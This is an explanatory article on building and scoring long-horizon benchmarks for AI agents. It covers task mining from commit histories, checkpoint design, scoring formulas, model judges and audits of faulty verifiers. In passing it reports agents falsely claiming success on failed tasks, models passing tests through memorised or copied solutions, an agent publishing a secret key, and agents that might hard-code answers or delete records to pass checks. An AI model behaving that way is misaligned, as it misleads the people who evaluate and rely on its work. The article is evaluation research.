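1. It collects the commits on the project's main branch between two releases and removes those that do not touch the product's source code. A language model proposes which folders contain that code, and a person checks the proposal.
2. It looks for links between commits. It records which earlier commit last changed each line that a later one edits, which functions and classes each commit changes, and which files tend to change together.
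3. A language-model agent picks out "seed" commits that introduce a new theme, usually fewer than 20. Other agents gather related commits around each seed, and a coordinating agent assigns every commit to exactly one milestone.
4. Most dependencies between milestones follow from the links between lines of code. An agent adds less obvious ones, such as a call to a function in another file. It also splits very large milestones and merges very small ones.
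5. Agents rebuild the code for each milestone by applying the commits to the starting release in dependency order. If a commit conflicts with the rebuilt code, they usually add a missing dependency, and sometimes they move the commit to another milestone.
6. Agents set up a working environment for each milestone and find its tests. They run the tests three times and discard any that give inconsistent results.

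The fifth step is necessary because a project's history records the order in which people finished their work, which may differ from the order in which the parts depend on one another. Changing the order can break the code. In the rebuilt versions, the test software found 3,563 of the 4,090 tests mentioned in the commits, a *test-collection rate* of 87.1%, so about one test in eight was unavailable as a check. This rate does not measure how many tests an agent passes.

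The agent being tested also needs instructions. A language model drafts them from the developers' code changes, and people revise them. Deng and colleagues revised the instructions for 71% of the milestones. Of these revisions, 39% removed hints about how to write the code and 31% removed hints about the tests.

The finished benchmark has 98 graded milestones from seven projects, with 109 dependencies between them. Models scored above 80% on separate milestones but at most 38% when they worked through them in sequence and had to build on their own earlier work. Milestones in scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, average 97 tests for new functions, while those in the other six projects average between one and eight.

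Deng and colleagues compared DeepCommit's graph of one scikit-learn release with a graph made by a person. The person sorted 373 commits into 14 milestones, while DeepCommit kept 201 of those commits and sorted them into 12. On the shared commits, the two groupings had an adjusted Rand index of 0.538. (This index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement.)

DeepCommit's milestones matched the person's best where a change had clear technical boundaries. DeepCommit put 71 of the 80 shared commits in the person's documentation milestone into a single milestone. But it split the 37 shared commits in the person's "stability fixes" milestone across eight, because the fixes touched different parts of the code despite their common purpose.

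The graphs also differ in their share of strong dependencies, where the later milestone breaks without the earlier one. DeepCommit marked 8 of its 14 dependencies as strong, while the person marked only 2 of 19. A tester who relied on DeepCommit's graph could conclude that the work formed a longer chain than the developers would recognise. The comparison covers one release of one project and doesn't establish which graph is right.

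Mining also excludes some kinds of work more than others. DeepCommit dropped 39% of scikit-learn's small independent bug fixes and 73% of the commits that modernised its build system. Its tasks come from well-known public projects, so models may have seen the solutions during training. A tester also cannot choose a task's length freely, because the project's history limits which sequences are available.

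In *EvoArena*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a simpler method to mine commit histories. They group neighbouring commits by their messages, inspect the code changes by hand, and keep the milestones in chronological order. Each milestone starts from the reference solution to the previous one, so an agent's mistakes do not carry over. Their "chain accuracy" counts a chain only if the agent solves every task in it. This measures consistent success across related tasks, but unlike the sequences in SWE-Milestone, it does not measure how well an agent copes with its own earlier errors.

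### Writing a whole workflow by hand

*OSWORLD 2.0* (2026), a benchmark from XLANG Lab and its collaborators, contains 108 tasks on desktop computers and websites. Its designers object to lengthening tasks by repeating an operation or joining unrelated subtasks, and want the difficulty to come from steps that depend on one another. By this standard, HORIZON's question about a brush and two orders combines three short tasks in one message.

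One task asks the agent to submit an expense claim. The agent must follow a tutorial, find the correct amount among untidy receipts, trace the order through email and bank records, and get employee details from an old report. A new email changes the situation during the run, and the agent can resolve one inconsistency only by asking the user. The agent therefore has to decide which information matters and keep its decisions consistent. Three unrelated questions would hardly test these abilities.

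Trained annotators wrote about 90% of the tasks. They studied a field through tutorials, documentation and use of the software. Then they drafted workflows based on online discussions, tutorials and their own work, and specified the instruction, the input files and the expected final state. A second annotator reviewed each draft for feasibility and ambiguity.

The team then built an environment in which names, dates, amounts and earlier messages agreed across the files and websites. Two people completed each task, and several agents attempted it. These attempts exposed solutions that the annotator had not foreseen and gaps in the scoring. The median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the first OSWorld.

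Other sources of tasks worked less well. Interviews with professionals produced good tasks but were expensive. Questionnaires were cheap, but few of the proposed tasks were usable. A language model generated many ideas quickly, but it tended to invent unrealistic files and string together unrelated operations. It also overlooked alternative solutions, which made the scoring easier to exploit, so *OSWORLD 2.0* used the model only to suggest ideas.

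The objection to joined tasks is convincing if the aim is to predict how an agent will handle office work. But each realistic workflow has only one length. A two-hour task may contain more hidden information, more interruptions and more difficult software than a ten-minute one, so a lower success rate does not show that length caused the failures. Shortening the expense claim by removing stages might make it less realistic.

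Controlled extension makes a task somewhat less realistic, but the tester knows what changed between versions. The tester can run one agent on the same base task at several lengths, as Zhao recommends. Generated variants are also easier to replace if the originals leak into training data.

Repetitive work can be worth testing too. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* gives the example of Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business. The decisions are simple, but a run can exceed 20 million tokens. If the deployed agent will spend weeks processing similar orders, a long series of similar orders is a realistic test.

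Hand-written workflows are the best choice for predicting performance in a particular job. Mined histories suit a company that wants to know whether a coding agent can maintain a growing program without breaking earlier features. Depth extension is preferable for finding the point at which performance collapses if the suspected problem is a chain of dependent stages. Breadth extension is better for testing whether an agent loses track of several separate goals.

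### Separating depth from difficulty

Even a controlled extension can confuse the effect of a longer chain with the effect of harder stages. Peng and colleagues propose a two-by-two design for coding tasks that varies these factors separately. The shop could use it with four stages in every version:

| | Easier stages: add an optional nickname | Harder stages: divide untidy names |
|---|---|---|
| **No stage needs another** | Change the schema for suppliers, the storage code for staff, the programming interface for couriers and the client for customers | The same four changes, but for divided names |
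| **Each stage needs the one before** | Make all four changes for customers, in order | The same four changes, but for divided names |

Each version changes each layer of the software once. In the top row, the tester has already completed the other layers correctly, so a mistake in the supplier schema cannot affect the staff storage code. In the bottom row, a faulty customer schema can cause errors in all the work that follows.

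Peng and colleagues say that testers should measure the difficulty of a stage instead of declaring it. The tester would start the agent on each stage from a snapshot in which the earlier work is correct, and record how often it passes. Within each column, the pass rates in the top and bottom rows should be about the same. If they are not, the tester has to adjust the stages. The tester must also repeat the measurements for every new agent, because the difficulty of a stage may differ between agents.

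Suppose the agent passes 95% of the easier stages and 80% of the harder ones when it attempts each stage separately. If nothing else mattered, it would complete 81% of the easier four-stage tasks and 41% of the harder ones, whether the stages were independent or dependent. If it actually completes 81% of the easier tasks with independent stages but only 60% of those with dependent stages, the dependence causes the loss of 21 percentage points, because both sets of tasks have the same number of stages and the stages are equally difficult when attempted separately.

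Independent stages should also be tested in a single run. Peng and colleagues note that unrelated tasks can affect one another through the model's context, for example when text from the supplier task distracts the agent during the staff task. If both rows fall below 81%, the longer run itself may be causing failures.

The comparison should use completion rates rather than partial scores. If a failed stage blocks all later ones, an agent with a 95% chance of passing each stage it reaches would earn an average partial score of 88% on the dependent chain and 95% on the independent stages. This gap appears even if dependence doesn't affect the agent's ability at each stage, because the agent never gets a fair attempt at the blocked stages.

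The separate pass rates need to be accurate because small errors compound. If the true rate for each stage is 92% instead of 95%, the predicted completion rate for four stages falls from 81% to 72%, and nearly half of the apparent shortfall in the example disappears. A tester would need about 70 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between completion rates of 81% and 60% with a conventional statistical test.

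*AgentCE-Bench* (2026) has separate controls for length and difficulty. The agent must fill between 1 and 17 empty slots in a plan, and the tester can add up to 10 decoys. A decoy meets the requirements of its own slot but breaks the rules for the whole plan. The controls are not fully independent, because the decoys are divided among the slots. If there are ten decoys, a plan with one empty slot has all ten in that slot, while a plan with 17 averages less than one per slot. Adding slots without adding decoys can therefore make each choice easier. The slots also share overall rules, so a longer task has more choices that constrain one another.

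*UltraHorizon* (2025) varies the number of hidden rules an agent must discover in a grid world from one to five, with no limit on exploratory attempts. Performance still fell sharply as the number of rules rose, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of sustaining reasoning and memory over a long task. This explanation assumes that a rule is as easy to find among four others as it is alone, but each rule may be harder to identify if several affect the outcome of the same experiment. A tester could check this by revealing four of the five rules and measuring how often the agent finds the last.

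## How is an intermediate state checked automatically?

A checkpoint works like a function that takes something a program can observe, such as a file, a database table, a web page or the log of the agent's actions, and returns yes or no, or a number between 0 and 1 for partial success. The agent's report that it has finished is a poor input. In *StressWeb* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 149 tasks on ten purpose-built websites, eight models from 2025 often declared success on tasks they had failed. When the testers changed the sites to require double clicks for some actions, the agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they had achieved.

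### Checks during the run

After every action, Bai and colleagues automatically save the structure of the web page and compare it with the expected conditions, using scripts written for the task. Typical checkpoints are reaching a particular page, filling in the required fields correctly and triggering the intended action. The team wrote the tasks first, listed the pages, actions and changes of state that each task should involve, and then built the websites to match.

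These checks show roughly when a run went wrong. They also catch brief states, such as a completed form that disappears once the agent submits it. The paper's main scores are the shares of checkpoints that agents passed, although the text often calls them success rates. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest score on the unmodified sites, 61.4%, but the share of tasks it finished could be much lower.

Checking against a list of expected pages can penalise an agent that reaches the same result by another route. The tester also has to decide how to score a condition that is met and later stops being true. In the online shop's migration, an agent may keep the old name column for a while so that the unfinished client still works, then remove it at the end. A check for the old column would pass halfway through the run and fail after the removal, although the agent did nothing wrong.

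In other cases the later change is a mistake, for example when work on the client damages the customer table. If a passed checkpoint can't be revoked, the agent keeps credit for a stage it has since broken. It is safer to record both when each condition first held and whether it still holds at the end. The final score should then require only the conditions that the finished shop must meet.

Checks must not interfere with the run. Testing the shop's storage code means saving a customer, which would leave an extra row in the agent's database, so the tester should do this on a copy. The agent should not see the results unless it would receive the same information in real use.

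*LH-Bench* (Gupta and Chandwani, 2026) deliberately returns some check results to the agent. In one part of the benchmark, agents build websites from 33 designs made in Figma, a design program. When an agent previews its site, two of the three harnesses automatically check for crashes, blank pages and broken page addresses, then send back a diagnosis and the next action required. Agents recovered from 415 of 590 errors across all three harnesses, but the recovery rate was highest, at 74%, in OpenAI's Codex, the harness without the automatic messages. The results therefore do not show that the messages caused the recoveries.

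### Checks on the final state

In *OSWORLD 2.0* and *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, the checks run only after the agent has stopped. *OSWORLD 2.0* averages 27.25 checkpoints per task, about 2,900 in total. Each of its simulated websites keeps its data in a structured file. A setup program writes the starting data, and after the run the verifier reads the final data and any files the agent uploaded.

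The verifier compares this final state with all the checkpoints, whatever order the agent worked in. An agent that fills in the expense form before looking for the receipts can earn the same credit as one that collects the receipts first. This is useful because long tasks can usually be completed in several valid ways.

A final-state check can credit an early stage only if that stage left a trace. Correct employee details in the submitted claim suggest that the agent found the old report containing them, but it might have guessed them. The check can also miss a temporary state, as with HORIZON's read-only file. And if the agent split the shop's customer names correctly but later damaged them, the final state looks the same as if it had never split them correctly.

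Final-state checks work well when the requirements change during a run. In one *OSWORLD 2.0* task, the agent prepares a purchase order under budget rules that a manager has posted in a chat channel. New messages then allow an exception for one item, and later ones raise the hardware budget and change the approved supplier, so an order that followed the original rules is now wrong. A final-state check needs only the last set of rules, whereas a check during the run would also have to account for which messages had arrived.

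### Checks on logs

A log records the order of events and some temporary states that a final check misses. TheAgentCompany, a benchmark by Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), uses logs alongside checks of files, websites and chat messages. Its 175 tasks take place in a simulated software company where language models play the agent's colleagues.

In one task, the agent must summarise a project's progress. It earns one point for opening the analytics page, three for collecting the required figures and one for posting the summary in the right channel. An agent that got the same figures another way would lose the first point, although its summary would be just as good.

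A record of the agent's behaviour is more useful when the behaviour is itself a requirement. In a tax task, five points depend on answering 16 questions on a form correctly, and three on asking the finance director about two ambiguous questions. Even if the form is correct, the agent might have guessed, so the chat history is needed to prove that it asked.

However, logs often leave out the final state. In *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (Qin, Yin and Wang, 2026), five people rated agents' progress from logs alone. They gave runs that had passed the official tests an average of 8.9 out of 10 and runs that had failed 7.9, so much of the difference between passing and failing was evidently not visible in the logs.

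A tester should score most stages on the final state, use logs to check required behaviour that leaves no other trace, and run checks during the task to find where a failure began.

### Yes-or-no, graded and repeated checks

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* uses three kinds of check:

- A *binary* check returns 0 or 1. It might test whether a service responds on the expected port or whether every test of the program passes.
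- A *graded* check returns a number between 0 and 1. If an agent has to reproduce a measurement, it gets full credit within a set tolerance, and the credit falls in a straight line to zero as the error grows.
- A *repeated-episode* check returns the share of games, levels or audits in which the agent succeeded, or its average reward across them. An agent that wins seven levels out of ten gets 0.7.

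The episodes in a repeated-episode check all belong to one run. They show whether the agent can repeat a success within that run, but the tester still needs several runs to estimate the completion rate.

The verifier combines the results in a weighted average. If a task has K checks, and check k has the result rₖ and the weight wₖ, the score is

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K).

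Suppose a service earns 1 for starting correctly, a reproduced measurement earns 0.75, and the final program earns 0.7 for succeeding in 70% of its episodes. If the final program has a weight of 2 and the others each have a weight of 1, the score is (1 + 0.75 + 2 × 0.7) / 4, or about 0.79. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* uses equal weights by default but sometimes gives the final goal more weight.

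If all checks have equal weight, the parts of a task with more checks count for more of the score. If a tester writes nine checks for the shop's schema and one for its client, the schema accounts for 90% of the score. In TheAgentCompany, task writers assign points to each checkpoint according to its importance, and someone else checks that the points are consistent with other tasks. In one task, the agent gets one point for downloading a database program, three for building it and two for starting its server. Building it is worth more because the agent must change a setting first.

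Graded checks suit measurements where a nearly correct result has some value, but they can be misleading when every item has to be right. If an agent splits 9,900 out of 10,000 customer names correctly, a graded check returns 0.99, but the shop will address a hundred customers by the wrong name. The tester can record the 0.99 to diagnose the problem and still count the checkpoint as failed.

When a benchmark counts a task as solved once it reaches a certain score, an agent can pass without fully meeting every check. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* sets this threshold at 0.95. If a task has ten equally weighted checks, an agent that earns half credit on one graded check and full credit on the rest still reaches 0.95, but an agent that fails one binary check gets at most 0.90. The best model's pass rate of 28.3% falls to 19.6% if only perfect scores count.

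### Hidden test cases

When the final result is a program, checking it takes more than inspecting its code or running it on examples the agent has already seen. Many tasks in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* give the agent a broken data-processing project to repair. The tests the agent can see cover only the commands, the file formats and a few simple examples, and they count for little of the score.

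Most of the score comes from hidden cases that the verifier generates when it runs. The verifier may rename fields, remove values, add noise, rotate images or use a different coordinate convention. An agent that hard-codes the answers to the visible examples will fail these cases. The reference solution must pass all of them, and the instruction must make clear what kinds of input the program should handle.

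### Rewarding a finished task

A weighted average gives an almost complete task nearly as much credit as a complete one. TheAgentCompany avoids this by reserving half the score for finishing. Its formula is

S = 0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × F,

where F is 1 if the agent passes every checkpoint and 0 otherwise.

Xu and colleagues illustrate this with a project-management task worth eight points. The agent moves unfinished work to the next planning period (2 out of 2) and notifies the people responsible (1 out of 1). It downloads the code but fails to measure how much of it the tests cover (1 out of 2). It does not share a report (0 out of 2) or respond to feedback on it (0 out of 1). Its score is therefore 0.5 × 4/8 + 0 = 0.25. With seven points it would score 0.44, and with all eight it would score 1.

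The formula also makes published scores harder to interpret, but a reader can reverse it to find the share of points a model earned. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the 2024 and 2025 models that Xu and colleagues tested, completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. It therefore earned an average of 2 × 39.3 − 30.3 = 48.3% of the available points. The completed tasks contributed 30.3 percentage points of that average, and the other 18 came from the 69.7% of tasks it failed, so it earned about 26% of the available points on the failed tasks.

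Qin and colleagues use a milder version in one of their two scores. They add the official test result to the checklist as a single item. On a ten-item checklist, a run that meets the nine other requirements but fails the official test scores 0.90. The size of this penalty depends on the length of the checklist, whereas TheAgentCompany always reserves half the score.

The choice of formula makes a large difference for the shop. If its four checkpoints have equal weight and the migration is complete only when all four pass, the scores are:

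| Scoring rule | Two checkpoints passed | Three passed | All four passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 |
| One extra item for the finished task | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1 |
| TheAgentCompany | 0.25 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Outcome scoring | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Inferred credit and gates

A correct final result can be evidence that the earlier stages are correct. If a new customer enters both names in the shop's client and they appear correctly in the database, the path from the client to the database must work. If a separate check of the storage code then fails, the check itself may be at fault.

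TheAgentCompany applies this reasoning by giving the agent full credit when a verifier has misjudged an intermediate step but the final product is sound. Qin and colleagues apply it only to checklist items that correspond to a test in the official verifier. If the agent passes the official verifier, a script marks all these items as met, because the verifier has already tested them. If the agent fails, the script leaves the items unchanged, because a failure does not show which requirement the agent missed.

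A correct final result is evidence that an earlier stage was completed only if the result depends on that stage. A new customer's names can be correct even if the agent never changed the records of the thousands of existing customers. The skippable subtasks in Wan and colleagues' chains would cause the same problem, since an agent could receive credit for subtasks it had skipped.

A *gate* is a condition that cancels some or all of the credit if it is not met. The tester can multiply the weighted average by 1 if the condition holds and by 0 if it does not. Gates are useful when an agent can pass the checkpoints while doing serious harm. In one run of *OSWORLD 2.0*, for example, an agent uploaded a code project but also published a secret access key in one of its files. The benchmark covers such side effects in separate safety reports.

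A gate gives a harmful run with nine completed stages the same score as a run with none, so the tester should also report the score from before the gate is applied. Qin and colleagues give each run a partial score and a separate yes-or-no result for whether it violated any item on the checklist.

### Model judges with checklists

No simple program can decide whether an email suits its reader or an edited photograph looks right. For such questions, a checklist narrows what a model judge has to decide.

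*OSWORLD 2.0* uses model judges for 11.53% of the total score and for no more than half the score of any task. The judges answer yes-or-no questions instead of giving an overall mark. The designers tested each judge's instructions on correct results and on incorrect results that were easily mistaken for correct ones, and accepted the instructions only if the judge was consistently accurate. The judge in the main experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the models under test, so a different judge would have been better. In TheAgentCompany, 51 tasks involve a model judge, but the verifier looks for keywords first and uses the model only as a fallback.

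Writing a checklist for every task takes a lot of work, so Qin and colleagues automate it for tasks that already have a pass-or-fail verifier. People write general rules for what counts as a valid item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then reads a task's instruction and verifier and writes the items, without seeing any runs or the reference solution. Each item must include an exact quotation from the instruction. A program rejects an item if the quotation is not in the instruction or if the item refers to a test that does not exist. For the 87 tasks of SkillsBench, which tests whether written procedures help agents, this method produced 713 items, with a median of eight per task.

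A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the log of a run and marks each item YES, NO or ABSTAIN. It may use tool outputs and the displayed contents of files, but not the agent's claims. It abstains if the log does not contain enough evidence. The score is

number of YES items / (number of YES items + number of NO items).

Abstentions are left out of the score, so a run with three YES items, one NO and four abstentions scores 0.75. A run with six YES items and two NOs gets the same score from twice as many decided items. Qin and colleagues therefore also report the share of items that the judge was able to decide. Counting abstentions as failures would widen the average score gap between runs that passed the official tests and runs that failed them, but it would penalise agents for evidence missing from the log.

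To compare these scores with human judgement, annotators read the logs of 96 runs on 12 tasks and ranked runs on the same task against each other. This table shows how often each automatic method agreed with their preferences:

| Method | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| Checklist from the instruction and verifier | 73.0% |
| TICK, an earlier method of generating checklists | 69.1% |
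| One overall mark from the judge | 61.3% |
| Five general questions, the same for every task | 56.9% |

The checklist did clearly better than the overall mark, but its lead over TICK is small, and the number of usable comparisons differed between methods. It was also only moderately related to people's ratings of overall progress, with a rank correlation of 0.38. (People did not agree closely on these ratings either.)

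The checklist's advantage over the overall mark is less certain when both are judged against the official test result. Passing runs scored higher than failing ones in 68.9% of comparisons with the checklist and 61.9% with the overall mark, counting ties as half. On matched runs, Qin and colleagues estimate the difference at 5.6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 11.8, so the true difference could be zero.

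Judging from logs works badly when the decisive evidence is in the code. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, the judge abstained on 42.1% of the items. It could score 74 pairs of runs, each with one successful and one unsuccessful run on the same bug, and it gave both runs the same score in 58 pairs. In one pair, both runs met all three requirements on the checklist, and only the official tests showed that one had failed.

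Gupta and Chandwani rely more on model judges because much of the work in their benchmark has no single correct result. They tie each criterion to something a judge can find in the log or the output. For example, a judge can check whether an agent saved the design's colours and spacing in a file before building the parts of the page, which leaves much less room for disagreement than a criterion like "planned the work well".

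Three models graded 92 website runs on a scale from 1 to 5. Agreement between pairs of judges averaged a kappa of 0.60 with four criteria written by experienced engineers and 0.46 with eight written by a language model. Gupta and Chandwani credit the engineers for the higher agreement, but the two sets of criteria also differ in number and content. Agreement also varied among the engineers' criteria, from 0.34 for how an agent structured the page components to 0.67 for how it checked its builds.

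Model judges can agree with one another and still be wrong. On individual runs, their grades barely agreed with a human expert's, with a kappa of 0.08 for the finished website and 0.06 for the process. Following a recommended procedure evidently did not guarantee a good website. Runs in Google's Gemini CLI harness received the highest average grade for checking builds, 3.45 out of 5, but the expert preferred their websites in only 31% of comparisons.

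The model judges and the expert did agree that Gemini CLI was the weakest of the three harnesses overall. This suggests model judges are more useful for comparing averages over many runs than for deciding whether one run passed a checkpoint. The evidence is limited, though, because one expert made all 135 comparisons.

### Checkpoints for the migration

The shop does not need a model judge, because a program can check every stage of its migration. Even so, it is easy to write checks that look sensible and pass work that is wrong:

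| Stage | Poor checkpoint | Sound checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Schema | The customer table has columns for given and family names | Every existing customer's two names match a hidden list of correct answers, and no customer has disappeared |
| Storage code | The code mentions both new columns | A hidden test program saves several customers through the storage code, restarts it and reads the same names back |
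| Programming interface | A request for a customer returns a success message | Requests for existing and newly created customers return the correct names in two separate fields, and a request for a customer who does not exist returns an error |
| Client | The sign-up page shows two boxes for names | A script fills in and submits the form, then finds exactly one new customer in the database with both names correct |

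An agent could pass the poor schema check by adding two empty columns with a single command. The sound version requires it to divide the names correctly. The hidden list should include a customer such as Anne Marie de Vries, whose family name is "de Vries", because a program that splits each name at the first space would get it wrong. The correct division must appear somewhere in the shop, for example on old invoices, or the check will test whether the agent can guess.

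The instruction should name the new columns and the fields that the API returns. Otherwise, the verifier might reject a correct migration because the agent called a column "surname" instead of "family_name". The instruction should not specify how to write the storage code, since the test program only needs to save and read customers.

All four checks should run on a copy of the shop after the agent stops. To find out when a stage broke, the tester can also save copies during the run and apply the same checks to them later. If any customer has disappeared, the tester could withhold credit for the other checks, so that an agent isn't rewarded for deleting difficult records.

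One fault can still cause several failures. If only the storage code is broken, the checks of the programming interface and the client will fail too, and the run will get a partial score of 0.25. This score fairly reflects how much of the shop works, but it makes three parts look faulty. To locate the fault, the tester can replace the agent's storage code with the reference version and rerun the last two checks. If both pass, three of the agent's four parts work correctly.

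## How can the checks themselves give wrong results?

A verifier can reject correct work or accept wrong work. Even rare false rejections matter on long tasks, because they compound like an agent's mistakes. Tasks in *OSWORLD 2.0* have about 27 checkpoints on average. If an agent must pass all 27 and each one wrongly rejects 1% of correct work, a perfect agent will still fail 1 − 0.99²⁷, or about 24%, of its runs.

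This table gives the completion rate of a perfect agent:

| Correct work rejected by each check | 10 checks | 27 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99% | 97% | 90% |
| 1% | 90% | 76% | 37% |
| 5% | 60% | 25% | 0.6% |

If longer versions of a task also have more checks, the checks will wrongly fail more correct runs, and a tester could mistake the lower pass rate for a collapse in the agent's performance. Keeping wrongful failures below 5% with 27 checks requires each check to reject no more than about one correct result in 530.

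The partial score hardly shows the problem, since a perfect agent would still average 99% with the 1% error rate. But 87% of its wrongly failed runs would fail exactly one check, so a tester should first inspect runs with a single failed check.

The calculation assumes that wrong rejections occur at random, but a faulty check often rejects the same valid approach every time. If 1% of the roughly 2,900 checks in *OSWORLD 2.0* had this fault and were spread randomly across the tasks, about 26 of the 108 tasks would contain at least one. An agent that always chose the rejected approach would fail every run on those tasks. Repeating the runs would strengthen the false impression that the agent can't do them.

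### Measured error rates

Peng and colleagues cite an audit by Huang and colleagues (2026) in which a judge reviewed runs that verifiers had already graded. The judge disagreed with 1.4% of the verdicts from hand-written verifiers and 32.4% of those from tests inherited from software projects. Some of these disagreements may be the judge's mistakes. The audit also appeared in the paper that introduced DeepSWE, a coding benchmark with hand-written verifiers, so its authors had a stake in the comparison. Still, the difference is very large, and OpenAI's audits of two benchmarks with inherited tests suggest why.

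SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems that OpenAI selected in 2024 from a pool of 1,699, after three experts had reviewed each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of the 138 problems that the o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so solutions without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for work that the description had not requested. One description asked for a fix to a single mathematical bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.

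The 59.4% applies only to problems that were hard for o3. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. If no agent could pass these, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the apparent room for improvement may therefore have consisted of faulty problems.

Some models passed faulty tests because they had seen the answers during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning mentioned the software version that had introduced the parameter. An overly strict test can thus pass a model that remembers the answer and fail one that solves the problem independently.

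OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents and a researcher reviewed the flagged tasks and confirmed that 200 were broken (27.4% of the benchmark). A separate review, with five engineers per task, found 249 (34.1%). Overall, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. The reviewers found overly strict tests, unstated requirements, misleading instructions, and tests that let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers reviewed only flagged tasks, so they could not find broken tasks that the filter had missed.

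Models can pass some broken tasks. The best pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had reached 80.3%, so even if the top model solved every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones. Incomplete tests could explain some of these passes, and so could copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis dropped the benchmark from its rankings after finding that some models had taken solutions from the projects' commit histories.

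Tests of agents that operate websites and desktop programs have similar problems. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found that 15.3% of the audited failures across five benchmarks were wrong verdicts (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). About two thirds of these were verifier errors, and the rest were broken tasks. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found errors in the other direction. The benchmarks' own verifiers accepted more than 20% of the runs that the paper's new verifier counted as failures, although the new verifier may have been wrong about some of them.

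### A disputed collapse

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models' accuracy collapsed on long puzzles, and critics blamed the test. The models had to write out full solutions without tools. A program then carried out the moves one by one and marked the whole solution wrong if any move was illegal.

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and never places a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks needs at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 disks need 31 moves and 8 disks need 255. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost all of the 5-disk puzzles. The models' success rates began to drop sharply at 7 or 8 disks and soon fell to nearly zero.

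The models did even worse on River Crossing. In this puzzle, actors and their (human) agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present. Most models failed with three pairs, a puzzle that takes only 11 moves to solve.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, pointed out that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. With six or more pairs, a three-person boat can't bring everyone across safely, yet the verifier counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure. Lawsen also argued that the largest Tower of Hanoi solutions exceeded the 64,000-token output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, 13 disks need some 82,000 tokens. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, they were highly accurate, though Lawsen ran too few trials for a reliable estimate.

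The Apple team removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs from a later version of the paper, but the collapse remained. A solution for 8 disks needs only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the models failed well before the token limit. He suggests that they stopped early to keep their answers short. The move-by-move record is evidence against this, because with 8 disks the first wrong move typically came around move 40. Shojaee and colleagues also found that giving the models the algorithm did not help. Writing a program shows that a model knows the method, but not that it can carry out hundreds of moves without a mistake.

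The record also lets us test whether solution length alone explains the failures. If half the 8-disk runs had gone wrong by move 40 at a constant error rate, that rate would be about 1.7% per move. At that rate, the models would solve only 58% of the 5-disk puzzles, far fewer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. The error rate per move must therefore have risen as disks were added, so length alone does not explain the failures.

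In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the problem of long answers by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had reached. The model still struggled at around 8 disks. Two copies working together had trouble from 4 disks onwards, and often moved back and forth without breaking a rule or reaching the goal.

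On River Crossing, the newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did much better than the models Apple tested. It had little trouble with the smallest puzzles and reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, which takes up to 200 moves. It had the most difficulty with four or five pairs and a boat that holds three, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of how hard the puzzle is.

In a test by Sinha and colleagues later in 2025, GPT-5 completed 2,176 additions, more than the 2,047 moves needed to solve the Tower of Hanoi with 11 disks. This doesn't prove that GPT-5 could solve the puzzle, where each move depends on the last, but the thresholds in Apple's paper are a poor guide to what current models can do.

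The objection about impossible puzzles was right, and the Apple team could have found the fault by requiring a reference solution to every puzzle before testing any model. Output limits explain only failures on the largest towers.

### Work that passes but should not

A verifier that wrongly passes some failed runs can hide a collapse in an agent's completion rate on long tasks. Suppose an agent completes 1% of the longest tasks and the verifier also accepts 2% of its failed runs. The recorded completion rate is about 3%, and two thirds of the recorded successes are false. The same verifier would hardly affect the results on short tasks that the agent nearly always completes, because there are few failed runs to accept.

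Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, examined the official verifiers of six benchmarks by giving them solutions that were known to be right or wrong:

| Benchmark | Tasks tested | Faults found |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 146 | 33 tasks accept a solution with one step missing or one value slightly off; in 24 others, an agent that does nothing passes the database check |
| DeepSWE | 106 | 36 tasks give full marks after the removal of one block of changes from the reference solution |
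| Agents' Last Exam | 82 | 27 tasks accept a wrong solution or reject a correct one |
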